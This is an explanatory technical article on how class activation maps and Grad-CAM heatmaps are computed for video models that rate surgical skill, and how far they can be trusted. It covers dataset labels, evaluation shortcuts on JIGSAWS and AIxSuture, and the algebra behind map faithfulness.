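# Class activation maps for surgical skill assessment models: how they work and how far they can be trusted

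## What surgical skill classifiers learn from, and what a heatmap is asked to explain

Surgical skill assessment means judging how well a surgeon performs the manual part of an operation, including handling instruments, treating tissue gently and avoiding wasted movement. Training programmes use it to tell novices what to improve, and certifying bodies use it to decide who is ready to practise. Usually an experienced surgeon watches the trainee, in person or on video, and fills in a rating form. This takes a lot of the surgeon's time, which is expensive, and since the late 2010s researchers have trained neural networks to produce the rating from the video alone.

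A skill classifier is a network that takes a recording of a surgeon at work, often on a practice model rather than a patient, and returns a level such as "novice" or "expert", or a numerical score, without giving reasons. A class activation map (CAM) is one attempt to explain the rating. It is a heatmap drawn over the frames of the video, and its hot areas are meant to mark the places and moments that drove the rating. Some developers want trainees to learn from the maps directly. *Video-based Formative and Summative Assessment of Surgical Tasks using Deep Learning* (2022), which introduced a network named VBA-Net, offers heatmaps as formative feedback (low-stakes advice for practice) alongside a summative score for high-stakes decisions.

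The word "skill" refers to at least three different things in this literature, so it helps to know which one a rating measures before asking whether a map explains the rating.

### What the labels measure

A classifier learns from labelled recordings. The easiest label to obtain is experience, measured in hours. In JIGSAWS, the most widely used public dataset, participants with under 10 hours of robotic surgery are novices, those with over 100 hours are experts, and the rest are intermediates. Because this label describes the person, a video of an expert botching a suture is still labelled "expert".

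An expert rating instead scores the individual performance. The standard form is the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), on which a rater gives 1 to 5 points for each of several items. The sum of the items is the global rating score (GRS). Written descriptions anchor levels 1, 3 and 5. *Toward Cross-Rubric Surgical Skill Assessment via Joint Embedding Prediction* (Cheng, Abdul-Muhsin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a version in which a 1 for instrument handling goes to someone who "repeatedly makes tentative or awkward moves with instruments" and a 5 to someone whose moves are fluid. Other items, such as "flow of operation and forward planning", are harder to link to specific pixels.

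Timed exercises give a third kind of label. VBA-Net's training data came from pattern cutting, one of the five tasks in the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery certification programme. Scores for such exercises typically combine completion time with penalties for listed errors. The performance score in the public ROSMA dataset, for example, is based on completion time and penalty points, according to the systematic review *Technical skill assessment in minimally invasive surgery using artificial intelligence*. A cut-off then turns the score into pass or fail. Awkward technique lowers such a score only if it is slow or causes a listed error.

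One might hope that the labels roughly agree. JIGSAWS carries both hours and GRS, so Lefor, Harada and colleagues (2020), in *Motion analysis of the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set*, could compare them directly. These are the mean GRS values for each experience level, on a scale from 6 to 30:

| | Suturing | Knot tying | Needle passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 17.5 | 10.7 | 16.0 |
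| Intermediates | 25.1 | 17.1 | 14.0 |
| Experts | 16.3 | 17.7 | 12.4 |
| Correlation of level with GRS | 0.10 | 0.55 | −0.29 |

Only knot tying follows the expected pattern. In suturing the experts scored slightly below the novices, and in needle passing the order is reversed, though that correlation is not statistically significant. The dataset has only two experts and one rater's score for each trial, so the mismatch could come from the hours, the ratings or both. Either way, a network trained on hours and one trained on GRS have different things to learn from the same suturing videos, so a correct heatmap for one need not resemble a correct heatmap for the other.

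### From video to rating

Most skill classifiers contain convolutions. A convolutional filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. The network slides the filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map, and its values are high where the image matches the filter's pattern and low elsewhere. Early filters respond to edges and colours. Later filters take the feature maps of earlier ones as input and can respond to something like a needle tip.

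At the end the network boils its last feature maps down to one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_c$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for expert, intermediate and novice give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same amount to all three logits does not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. A CAM displays the last feature maps before a logit, weighted by their contribution to it.

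The main designs differ in how they handle the time dimension of video. *Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks* (Funke, Mees and colleagues, 2019) used filters that span several frames as well as height and width, so a feature map can respond to movement. Its network, I3D, is an image classifier "inflated" along the time axis. It processes snippets of 64 frames taken at 10 frames per second, a little over six seconds of surgery. During training, the method cuts each video into ten segments, draws one random snippet from each, and averages the ten outputs before comparing the result with the label. During testing, it averages the outputs for 25 evenly spaced snippets.

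The method averages predictions across snippets because nobody labelled individual snippets, and a clumsy surgeon has good moments. The predictions can differ between snippets as long as their average is correct. Without snippet labels, the training data didn't identify which six seconds showed the skill.

Funke and colleagues started from weights trained on Kinetics, a large collection of clips of everyday human actions. This mattered more than any other design choice they tested. With optical flow (a computed record of motion between frames) as input, accuracy on knot tying was 95.1% with the Kinetics weights. It fell to 41.0% when they trained the network from scratch, which is lower than the 44% that answering "novice" every time would have scored.

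Other groups run an ordinary image network on each frame and feed the results in sequence to a recurrent layer, such as a long short-term memory (LSTM), which keeps a running summary of the video. Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment Using Dynamics-and-Uncertainty-Aware...*, list this as one of the field's main approaches and note that some of these models also locate the gestures behind a rating.

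A skill classifier can also learn from motion alone, without images as input. In *An Automated Skill Assessment Framework Based on Visual Motion Signals*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tracked the instrument tip through 24 JIGSAWS suturing videos and gave their network only the tip's coordinates, speed, acceleration and jerk, along with the running time. The network distinguished three experience levels with 84.8% accuracy. It cannot respond to the background or the colour of a glove, because neither is in its input. A heatmap for this network can only be drawn along a timeline, because the network has no image to draw it over.

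Transformers are the most recent type. They cut the video into small patches, called tokens, and use a mechanism called attention to let each token draw information from all the others. Cheng and colleagues' model turns each of eight short clips into 2,688 tokens. Some transformers also process language, and researchers can prompt them. *X-AQA* (2026) describes a multimodal language model that scores suturing on eight items, using a prompt that contains the OSATS descriptions and tells it to act as a surgical skills examiner. It was trained on windows of up to 32 seconds, each labelled with the ratings of the whole recording. A window in which nothing goes wrong therefore has the same scores as a window from the same recording in which tissue is torn.

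### JIGSAWS, and how to pass a test by knowing the surgeon

JIGSAWS comes from Johns Hopkins University and Intuitive Surgical, the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot. Eight surgeons (four novices, two intermediates and two experts) each performed suturing, knot tying and needle passing on a bench-top model, up to five times per task. Some recordings were corrupted and lost, leaving 39 trials of suturing, 36 of knot tying and 28 of needle passing. Although the dataset is small, it appears in 21 of the 50 studies covered by *Technical skill assessment in minimally invasive surgery using artificial intelligence*.

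Its makers defined two ways to split the data for testing. Leave-one-supertrial-out (LOSO) holds back one trial of every surgeon, such as everyone's third attempt, and trains on the rest. Leave-one-user-out (LOUO) holds back all the trials of one surgeon. LOSO became the usual choice for skill assessment. For example, *SD-Net*, a network that recognises gestures and rates skill together, uses LOUO for its gesture results but LOSO for its skill results, in line with earlier work.

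Under LOSO, Funke and colleagues reached an accuracy of 100% on suturing, 96.4% to 100% on needle passing and 95.1% to 95.8% on knot tying. Their method used only video, yet it matched earlier methods that used the robot's motion records.

Rezaei and colleagues explain why the LOSO accuracies are weak evidence that a network recognizes skill. The JIGSAWS label depends only on the surgeon, and under LOSO every surgeon in the test set also appears in the training set with the same label. A network can therefore score 100% by identifying which of the eight surgeons is operating and outputting that surgeon's label. Handling habits, tempo or the arrangement of the scene could each be enough to identify the surgeon. Identity would then be a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in a dataset without being the skill that the label stands for.

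A classifier could do well under LOSO by recognizing surgeons rather than judging their skill. Rezaei and colleagues did not test this by training a network to identify surgeons and comparing it with their skill classifier, but their results are consistent with it. All twelve versions of their classifier scored 100% under LOSO on all three tasks, but between 75.0% and 97.3% under LOUO. Many of the LOUO scores are 75.0% or 87.5%, which equal six and seven out of eight. A model would get such scores if it were right about every video of some surgeons and wrong about every video of the others.

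Funke and colleagues thought the dataset was too small for LOUO, the seemingly obvious remedy, to produce meaningful results. When an expert is held out, the training data contain only one other expert, so the network has to learn what expertise looks like from one person. In their LOUO run on knot tying, the network classified most novices correctly but had trouble with intermediates and experts. They published the predictions from that run as a grid and gave no LOUO accuracies, so the figures of 86% to 100% that Rezaei and colleagues list for this network under LOUO do not come from the 2019 paper.

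Rezaei and colleagues' best version averages 96.9% under LOUO, but they chose it from the twelve after seeing the test results and call the figure an upper estimate. Even if the figure is accurate, it means that two experts resemble each other more than they resemble four novices in some way the network can detect. Two experts are too few to tell whether that similarity reflects skill.

### AIxSuture, and accuracy in 2026

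A larger dataset solves part of the problem. *AIxSuture* (Hoffmann, Funke and colleagues, 2024) analysed 314 videos, each about five minutes long, of 157 students performing open suturing on a practice model. A fixed camera filmed every student from above before and after an hour of training. Three raters scored each video on eight OSATS items, giving a GRS between 8 and 40. Videos with an average GRS below 16 are labelled "novice", those from 16 to below 24 "intermediate", and those at 24 or above "proficient". "Proficient" here means that a student sutured well that day, which is very different from "expert" in JIGSAWS.

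Both videos of a student are always placed together, in either the training data or the test data. A student can also be a novice in the first video and proficient in the second, so identity no longer determines the label. Other shortcuts are still possible. Scores rose clearly after the students' training, so any visible difference between the two sessions would help to predict them, although the standardised setting makes such differences less likely.

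On this dataset, the I3D design that had scored at least 95% on JIGSAWS reached only 74.6%, and a video transformer reached 73.2%. For comparison, one of the three raters matched the class implied by their average score on 84.0% of the test videos, and the other two matched it on 73.9% each. These figures are slightly inflated because each rater's own score makes up a third of the average. Half of the transformer's fourteen errors were on videos where at least one rater also disagreed with the consensus.

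By November 2026 Cheng and colleagues had raised the accuracy to 84.8%, matching the best of the three raters. Much of the gain came from the intermediate class, which everyone finds hardest. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the test set has only 46 videos. The lead over I3D is about five videos, and the standard error from sampling alone is roughly five percentage points.

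How the data were split also matters when interpreting results from newer datasets. For *SurgSkill-Bench*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 214 one-minute clips of simulation training with scores on six OSATS dimensions. Their video-only models ranked a high-scoring clip above a low-scoring one about 86% of the time. But they split the data by video and had incomplete records of who took part, so the same trainee may appear in both training and test data. They therefore make no claim about performance on new people. In *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, Barati, Ramirez Campos and Doyle (2026) found that 35 of 92 studies had no external validation, not even on a second task from the same dataset.

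### Faithful, plausible, valid

Suppose a skill classifier labels a video "expert", its heatmap highlights the needle driver, and a surgeon agrees that the region matters. This raises three separate questions, and the surgeon's agreement settles only one of them.

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model uses. If a map highlights the needle driver, but the needle driver made no difference to the "expert" logit, the map is unfaithful, however sensible it looks. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from the arithmetic of the method or from experiments on the network, not from a surgeon's opinion of the map.

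Plausibility is how well a map agrees with what a person expects the model to use. A surgeon's agreement with the map is evidence of plausibility, and so is a measured overlap between the hot area and the instruments. Dang and colleagues show attention heatmaps concentrated around hands, instruments and tissue, but they present these as selected examples and do not claim that the model reasons in a clinically meaningful way.

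A model is valid if it measures skill, which depends on the network and its labels. Researchers can investigate validity without a heatmap by testing the model on surgeons absent from its training data, comparing its output with independent ratings, or checking whether something trivial, such as the length of the recording, predicts the label equally well.

A faithful heatmap can reveal some shortcuts but not others. Suppose a network has learned to recognise the eight JIGSAWS surgeons. If it does so from the arrangement of the scene, a faithful map will highlight the background and expose the shortcut. But Rezaei and colleagues also name the surgeon's personal way of handling instruments as a possible giveaway. A network that relied on it would produce a faithful map with hot spots on the instruments, where a surgeon would want them, even though it was only recognising who was operating.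 The map shows where the network found its evidence, but not whether the pixels around a needle driver were evidence of skill or of identity.

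## How a class activation map is computed, and what the arithmetic guarantees

Two lines of algebra give an exact answer to part of the question of whether a class activation map is faithful to its model, but the proof only applies to networks whose last layers have a particular form.

### The original method

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, using photographs of everyday objects. They took well-known image classifiers, removed the dense layers near the end, and left only two steps between the last feature maps and the class scores. The first step is global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average over all positions. The second computes each class's score by multiplying each average by a weight specific to that class and adding up the products. In most of their networks, the change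 lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

Write $A_k(i)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $i$, and $N$ for the number of positions. Pooling gives

$$F_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_k(i)$$

If $w_k^c$ is the weight of feature $k$ for class $c$, the logit is

$$z_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k + b_c$$

where the bias $b_c$ is a constant that the network adds for class $c$ whatever the input. The class activation map uses the same weights, but applies them before the averaging:

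$$M_c(i) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(i)$$

Now average the map over all positions and swap the order of the two sums:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i M_c(i) = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_k(i)\right) = z_c - b_c$$

So each position contributes $M_c(i)/N$ to the logit, and these contributions plus the bias add up to the logit exactly. Setting every feature map to zero at position $i$ would change the logit by that position's contribution. This is true for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so it doesn't show that a network has learned anything sensible.

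Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum rather than an average, which only rescales the map. They also set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy in their networks.

Averaging each feature map, rather than taking its maximum, affects what the network learns. When Zhou and colleagues used the maximum, classification was about as accurate, but the error in locating objects, with five guesses allowed at the class, rose from 43.0% to 45.3%. They argue that averaging rewards the network for responding to every informative part of the object, whereas the maximum depends on only one position. In a skill classifier, averaging makes every moment of the performance count towards the rating, not only the moment when each feature is strongest.

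The map shown on screen is usually a processed version of $M_c$. Software enlarges it to the size of the image, and often removes negative values and divides the rest by the maximum. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, object that this rescaling is not part of the network's computation and that the displayed values no longer add up to the model's output. They tried to describe in a sentence what a displayed value means and found the result "hardly communicable even to experts". A weak map and a strong one can look identical after rescaling, so, as *CAPE* (2024) points out, separately rescaled maps are not comparable across classes. Removing the negative values also hides the positions that lowered the logit, which on an "expert" map could be the clumsy moments that a trainee most needs to find.

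### Maps over time, over space and for scores

Nothing in the derivation depends on what a "position" is. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating surgical skills from kinematic data using convolutional neural networks*, applied it to time alone. Their input was 76 motion variables from the da Vinci robot, sampled 30 times a second. The last convolutional layer has 32 feature maps, each a curve over time, so the map is also a curve:

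$$M_c(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{32} w_k^c A_k(t)$$

The network adds zeros to both ends of the recording before each convolution, so the curve stays as long as the recording and does not need to be enlarged.

For a video network with filters that span time and space, the map is $M_c(t,x,y)$, and its average over all three coordinates is the logit minus the bias. Averaging over only $x$ and $y$ gives a timeline, and averaging over only $t$ gives a single image. The average of either one is still the logit minus the bias.

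Many video models rate short snippets and then combine the results, as Funke and colleagues did with 25 snippets per video. If a model averages the snippets' logits, the average over all the snippets' maps equals the video's logit, apart from the bias. If it averages probabilities instead, the guarantee holds for each snippet's logit but not for the final rating, because the softmax is not linear.

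Zhou and colleagues noted that the method also works for regression. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues used it in *Accurate and interpretable evaluation of surgical skills from kinematic data* (2019) to explain predicted scores on six OSATS items. The network has one output per item and no softmax, so each item has its own map, and the average of that map plus the bias is the predicted score. The bias therefore affects how the map should be read. Suppose the predicted score is 3.5. With a bias of 3, the map averages 0.5, and its positive values mark moments that pushed the score above 3. With a bias of 0, the map averages 3.5, and even a mediocre moment can have a large positive value.

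### A worked example

Suppose a trial has four segments and the last layer has two feature maps, $A_1 = (4,0,0,0)$ and $A_2 = (0,2,0,0)$, with one value per segment. Their averages are 1 and 0.5. The classifier has no biases and two classes, novice with feature weights $(2,1)$ and expert with feature weights $(1,2)$.

The novice logit is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 = 2.5$, and the expert logit is $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 62% and 38%, so the rating is "novice". The novice map is $(8,2,0,0)$ and the expert map is $(4,4,0,0)$. Their averages are 2.5 and 2, which equal the logits.

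Segment 2 shows a weak hot spot on the novice map, but it favors the expert class overall. It contributes $2/4 = 0.5$ to the novice logit and $4/4 = 1$ to the expert logit, so without its contribution the novice lead would grow from 0.5 to 1. A trainee who looked only at the novice map would see this weak hot spot and a strong one in segment 1, and might wrongly conclude that both segments looked like a novice's work.

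### Different maps for the same ratings

The problem gets worse because some changes to the weights alter the map without altering the ratings. Adding 5 to the second weight of both classes gives $(2,6)$ for novice and $(1,7)$ for expert. Both logits rise by 2.5, so the probabilities stay the same. The probabilities would stay the same for any other recording too, because the two logits always rise by equal amounts. But the novice map becomes $(8,12,0,0)$, and its hottest segment moves from the first to the second.

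The table adds two more sets of weights that give the same ratings.

| Weights (novice; expert) | Novice map | Expert map | Logits | Probability of novice | Novice map minus expert map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1); (1, 2) | (8, 2, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 0, 0) | 2.5; 2 | 62% | (4, −2, 0, 0) |
| (2, 6); (1, 7) | (8, 12, 0, 0) | (4, 14, 0, 0) | 5; 4.5 | 62% | (4, −2, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 1); (−2, 2) | (−4, 2, 0, 0) | (−8, 4, 0, 0) | −0.5; −1 | 62% | (4, −2, 0, 0) |
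| (1, −1); (0, 0) | (4, −2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5; 0 | 62% | (4, −2, 0, 0) |

If software removed the negative values in the third row, the novice map would be hot only in segment 2, which is evidence for "expert". In the fourth row, the expert map is blank. Statisticians often write the model in the form shown in the fourth row. *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* explains that subtracting the weights of a chosen reference class from those of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged.

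Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, derive the general rule that adding $\delta$ to the weight of feature $k$ for every class leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds $\delta A_k(i)$ to every class's map. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove the broader result that adding any one map to every class's map leaves the prediction unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, had already concluded that individual logits are "meaningless on their own", because adding the same function of the input to all of them does not change the classifier.

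The last column of the table doesn't change from row to row. Subtracting one class's map from another's cancels whatever the two share, and the average of the difference map is the gap between the logits, apart from any difference in bias. Setpal and Liu show that, in a network without biases, these difference maps fully determine the probabilities. With averaging as the pooling step, their formula becomes

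$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[M_c(i) - M_j(i)\right]\right)}$$

In the example, the average difference is 0.5, and $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$ is 62%. The difference map $(4,-2,0,0)$ also correctly shows that segment 1 favoured "novice" and segment 2 favoured "expert". A map for a single class can't show why that class scored higher than another, because it leaves out the other class's evidence.

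With three skill levels, there is more than one difference map. If we add an intermediate class to the example, with weights $(1.5, 1.5)$ and a bias of 1, its map is $(6,3,0,0)$ and its logit is 3.25, the highest of the three. Its difference from novice is $(-2,1,0,0)$ and its difference from expert is $(2,-1,0,0)$. Segment 2 therefore supports "intermediate" over "novice" but counts against "intermediate" compared with "expert". The two difference maps cancel, so averaging them gives a blank map. The intermediate class wins only because of its bias, which appears on none of the maps because it doesn't belong to any segment.

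Another option is to explain the probability rather than the logit. According to *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), tracing the softmax output back through the network produces a weighted contrast between the classes. In the notation used here, the result is proportional to $M_c - \sum_j p_j M_j$, so likely alternatives are weighted more heavily than unlikely ones. A pass/fail model with a single sigmoid output (the two-class counterpart of the softmax) doesn't have this problem because, as Setpal and Liu note, its one map already contrasts the two outcomes.

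### How far weight decay helps

Nobody adds $(0,5)$ to the weights of a real network, and many developers train with weight decay, which discourages such additions by penalising the sum of the squared weights. The part of the weights that all classes share increases this penalty without improving any prediction. In the example, the penalty is 10 for the original weights and 90 after adding $(0,5)$. The lowest penalty that keeps the same predictions is 1, reached when the weights are $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$ and the shared part is zero. The novice map is then $(2,-1,0,0)$, exactly half the difference map. So if weight decay removed the shared part completely, a two-class model's ordinary maps would be correct contrasts.

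It may not do so before training stops. With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for class $c$'s weights is $(p_c - y_c)F$, where $F$ is the list of pooled features and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both $p_c$ and $y_c$ sum to 1 over the classes, so the gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the shared part at its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay rate $\lambda$, each step multiplies the shared part by $1-\eta\lambda$.

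This shrinkage would be extremely slow with the settings Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used: a learning rate of 0.001, a penalty of $10^{-5}$, and 1,000 epochs with one update per trial. JIGSAWS has at most 39 trials of a task, so training took fewer than 39,000 updates, and the shared part would have shrunk by less than 0.1%.

They used Adam, however, rather than plain gradient descent. Adam is an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step size according to the recent size of its gradients, and this can shrink or enlarge the shared part. *Spec2Weights* (2026) shows that if only the penalty acts on a weight, Adam moves that weight by about $\eta$ per step however small the penalty is, which is much faster than under plain gradient descent. But Adam's unequal step sizes also stop the class gradients from cancelling, so training can create a shared part.

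Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, measured this effect in language models, where the "classes" are the possible next words or word fragments. In their smaller models, the average of all the class vectors was 0.63 to 0.82 times as long as a typical class vector. With a version of Adam that uses the same step-size adjustment for every class, the ratio was 0.01 to 0.03. They trace the effect to the very uneven frequencies of words. Three skill levels are much more evenly distributed than 50,000 words, so the shared part in a skill classifier is probably smaller, but we can't infer how small from these figures.

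Rounding errors are another possible source. Liu, Cao and colleagues found in *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) that once the correct logit leads by more than about 16, standard 32-bit arithmetic breaks the cancellation, and the shared part can grow exponentially. This happened in long training runs without regularisation, so it is less of a worry for models that use weight decay.

The most direct evidence on heatmaps comes from image classifiers, and it is mostly reassuring about the part shared by all classes. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) compared ordinary maps with contrastive ones, which remove the shared part by subtracting the average of the other logits. It used four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and made the maps with Grad-CAM, a generalisation of class activation mapping that takes its weights from gradients. The subtraction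 barely changed the maps, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 on a scale where each map runs from 0 to 1.

Subtracting only the map for the second-highest-scoring class made a much larger difference, between 0.03 and 0.09. That is a typical change of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 at each point, or up to about a third of the colour scale. So even in networks where the shared part is negligible, a single-class map can be a poor guide to why the top class scored higher than the second. Weight decay doesn't help with this when there are more than two classes.

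Anyone who has a skill classifier's weights can check the part shared across classes by averaging the final-layer weights over the classes and comparing the average with the original weights. Computing the difference map is just as easy and makes this check unnecessary.

### What a position in the last layer depends on

The guarantee divides the logit among positions in the last layer, which are not the same thing as moments or places in the video. Each value in the last layer depends on a stretch of the input called its receptive field. If layer $l$ has filters of length $k_l$ and moves them in steps of $s_l$, the receptive field after $L$ layers is

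$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{m<l} s_m$$

The network of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues has three layers with filters of length 3 and steps of 1, so its receptive field is $r = 7$ samples. At 30 samples a second, each point on the map depends on 0.23 seconds of movement. If the filters in the first two layers moved in steps of 2, the receptive field would be 15 samples.

A quarter-second receptive field makes the maps precise but limits what the network can measure. After the last convolution, the network only weights and averages, so each logit or score for a whole trial is an average over quarter-second windows. Shuffling the windows would not change this average, and the trial's duration affects it only slightly, through the zeros added at the two ends. One of the six scores that the 2019 version predicts is "flow of operation", which a surgeon would judge from the order of events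 over minutes. The network can predict that score only from brief movements that correlate with it.

Deep video networks, by contrast, stack many layers, often with steps larger than 1, so the receptive field can exceed both the length of the snippet and the width of the frame. In principle, every position in the last layer can then depend on every pixel. A hot spot over the needle driver at second 3 might result from something at the edge of the frame at second 5, and the algebra would still hold.

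In practice, the heat often falls near its cause in photographs. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected area above 20% of each map's maximum. Their best network, trained without boxes, had a localisation error of 43% on ImageNet when allowed five guesses at the class. Most of the boxes were therefore right, although a well-placed box doesn't prove that the object caused the heat. Zhou and colleagues also found that finer maps located objects better, and removed layers from some networks to get a grid of about 14 by 14 cells. Enlarging a coarse grid to the size of a video frame makes it look smoother without adding detail.

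In transformers, a position in the last layer corresponds even less closely to a place in the image. Attention mixes information between patches, so a token in the last layer no longer stands for one region. Setpal and Liu give this as a reason why their maps don't extend naturally to transformers.

The derivation also takes the feature maps as given. Zhou and colleagues expect each filter to respond to some visual pattern within its receptive field, but the algebra doesn't identify that pattern. In the worked example, the value of 4 in segment 1 could come from a fumbled needle or from the colour of the practice pad, and the novice map would be $(8,2,0,0)$ in both cases. To tell these causes apart, we would have to change the video and run the network again.

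## Grad-CAM and heatmaps for 3D, recurrent and transformer video models

A class activation map is an exact weighted sum only when the network averages its last feature maps and then applies one linear layer. Networks that pass their frames to an LSTM, and most transformers, don't have this structure, so they have no single weight $w_k^c$ by which to multiply each feature map. Developers usually use Grad-CAM for these models instead.

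### The algorithm

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights of the last layer with averaged gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to one value in a feature map is the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes slightly. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on the input and store the feature maps $A_k$ of a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one.
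2. Choose a class $c$ and compute the gradient of its logit $z_c$ with respect to every value $A_k(i)$.
3. Average the gradients over the $N$ positions of each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative values to zero.

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(i)}, \qquad G_c(i) = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(i)\right)$$

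Grad-CAM does not require retraining the network. In place of the logit, it can also use any other number that the network computes by differentiable steps, such as a predicted OSATS score.

If the network does end in global average pooling and one linear layer, pooling divides each value by $N$ and the linear layer multiplies it by $w_k^c$, so the gradient is the same at every position:

$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(i)} = \frac{w_k^c}{N}$$

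Averaging therefore changes nothing, and $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/N$. Before step 4, the Grad-CAM map is the class activation map divided by $N$, a constant that software removes when it rescales the map. For these networks, Grad-CAM has the same guarantee as the original method and the same weakness, which is that a map for one class still includes whatever all the classes share.

For any other network, $\alpha_k^c$ only approximates what happens between the feature maps and the logit. Selvaraju and colleagues call it a "partial linearization".

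### Snippets, recurrent layers and video

Extending the formula to 3D convolutions only requires averaging the gradients over time as well as height and width. *Saliency Tubes* (Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues, 2019) maps a 3D network that takes 16 frames at a time, using the last layer's weights rather than gradients. In a clip of someone opening a door, the heat started on the moving hand, shifted to the door once the door moved, and stayed where the door had been after it left the frame. In a clip of someone stirring, a 2D network's maps were hot in every frame, while the 3D network's maps were hot only in some. Stergiou and colleagues conclude that 3D networks learn from movement, but they show only a handful of clips and report no measurements. They also discard feature maps whose class weight is below a threshold, so their maps no longer add up to the logit.

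*WSPolypNet* (2026) later applied the plain class activation map to a 3D network that detects polyps in colonoscopy video clips.

When a skill classifier averages the logits of many snippets, the gradient of the video's logit with respect to one snippet's features is the gradient of that snippet's own logit divided by the number of snippets. A developer can then compute a map for each snippet and join them, as long as the software doesn't rescale each map separately. If the model averages probabilities instead and the developer takes gradients of that average, the maps for confident snippets become fainter. With two classes, the softmax multiplies each snippet's gradient by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an undecided snippet and about 0.01 for one rated 99% expert, so the most clearly expert moments would be about 25 times fainter than the ambiguous ones.

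A map also shows nothing about frames that the network never received. Cheng and colleagues take eight four-second clips from each video and average three such passes. For the five-minute AIxSuture videos, that covers at most 96 of about 300 seconds, so a needle dropped in the remaining time would not appear on any map.

Recurrent layers add another choice. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to an image network followed by an LSTM that writes captions, by sending the gradient of the caption's log probability back through the LSTM to the last convolutional layer. In a video model, the LSTM receives features from every frame, and the gradient can differ from frame to frame. Averaging within each frame gives

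$$\alpha_k^c(t) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(t,x,y)}$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the feature map. Each frame then has its own weights, which reflect how the LSTM used that frame. Averaging over all the frames as well would erase this information. Both versions are reasonable things to call "Grad-CAM", so a paper needs to state which one it used.

### How finely a map can point

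I3D typically reduces a snippet of 64 frames at 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 8 by 7 by 7 cells. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and eight frames, or 0.8 seconds at 10 frames per second. The map of a six-second snippet therefore has 392 values.

| Network | Input | Last grid (time × height × width) | One cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 64 frames at 10 per second, 224 × 224 pixels | 8 × 7 × 7 | 0.8 s, 32 × 32 pixels |
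| Transformer of Cheng and colleagues | 16 frames at 4 per second, 224 × 384 pixels | 8 × 14 × 24 | 0.5 s, 16 × 16 pixels |
| Motion network of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues | 30 samples per second, no images | one value per sample | 0.03 s |

A needle tip four pixels wide fills 16 of the 1,024 pixels in an I3D cell, less than 2%. The cell has one value for everything inside it, so the map can't separate the tip from the jaws that hold the needle or the tissue beside it. A slip that lasts 0.2 seconds takes up two of the cell's eight frames, and the map can't separate it from the recovery. The map may be even less precise than this, because each cell's value can also depend on pixels and frames well outside the cell.

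Selvaraju and colleagues encountered this limit with photographs. Their 14 by 14 maps failed to highlight bicycles, and they attributed this to the thin bicycle frames and the coarse grid. Suture thread is thinner than a bicycle frame, and an I3D map has a quarter as many cells per video frame as their maps had per photograph.

The transformer's cells are smaller, but its video has fewer frames per second. At four frames per second, consecutive frames are 0.25 seconds apart, so a 0.2-second slip can fall between two frames and be missing from the network's input.

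### When averaging the gradients misleads

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, although later layers may use different parts of that map differently. Suppose a layer has one feature map with two positions, and the rest of the network computes

$$z = 3A(1) - A(2)$$

For $A = (1,2)$, the score is 1. The gradients are 3 and −1, their average is 1, and the Grad-CAM map is $(1,2)$. The map peaks at position 2, even though that position lowers the score. Setting $A(2)$ to zero would raise the score from 1 to 3.

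Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, fix this by multiplying each value by its own gradient before any averaging:

$$H_c(i) = \sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(i)}\,A_k(i)$$

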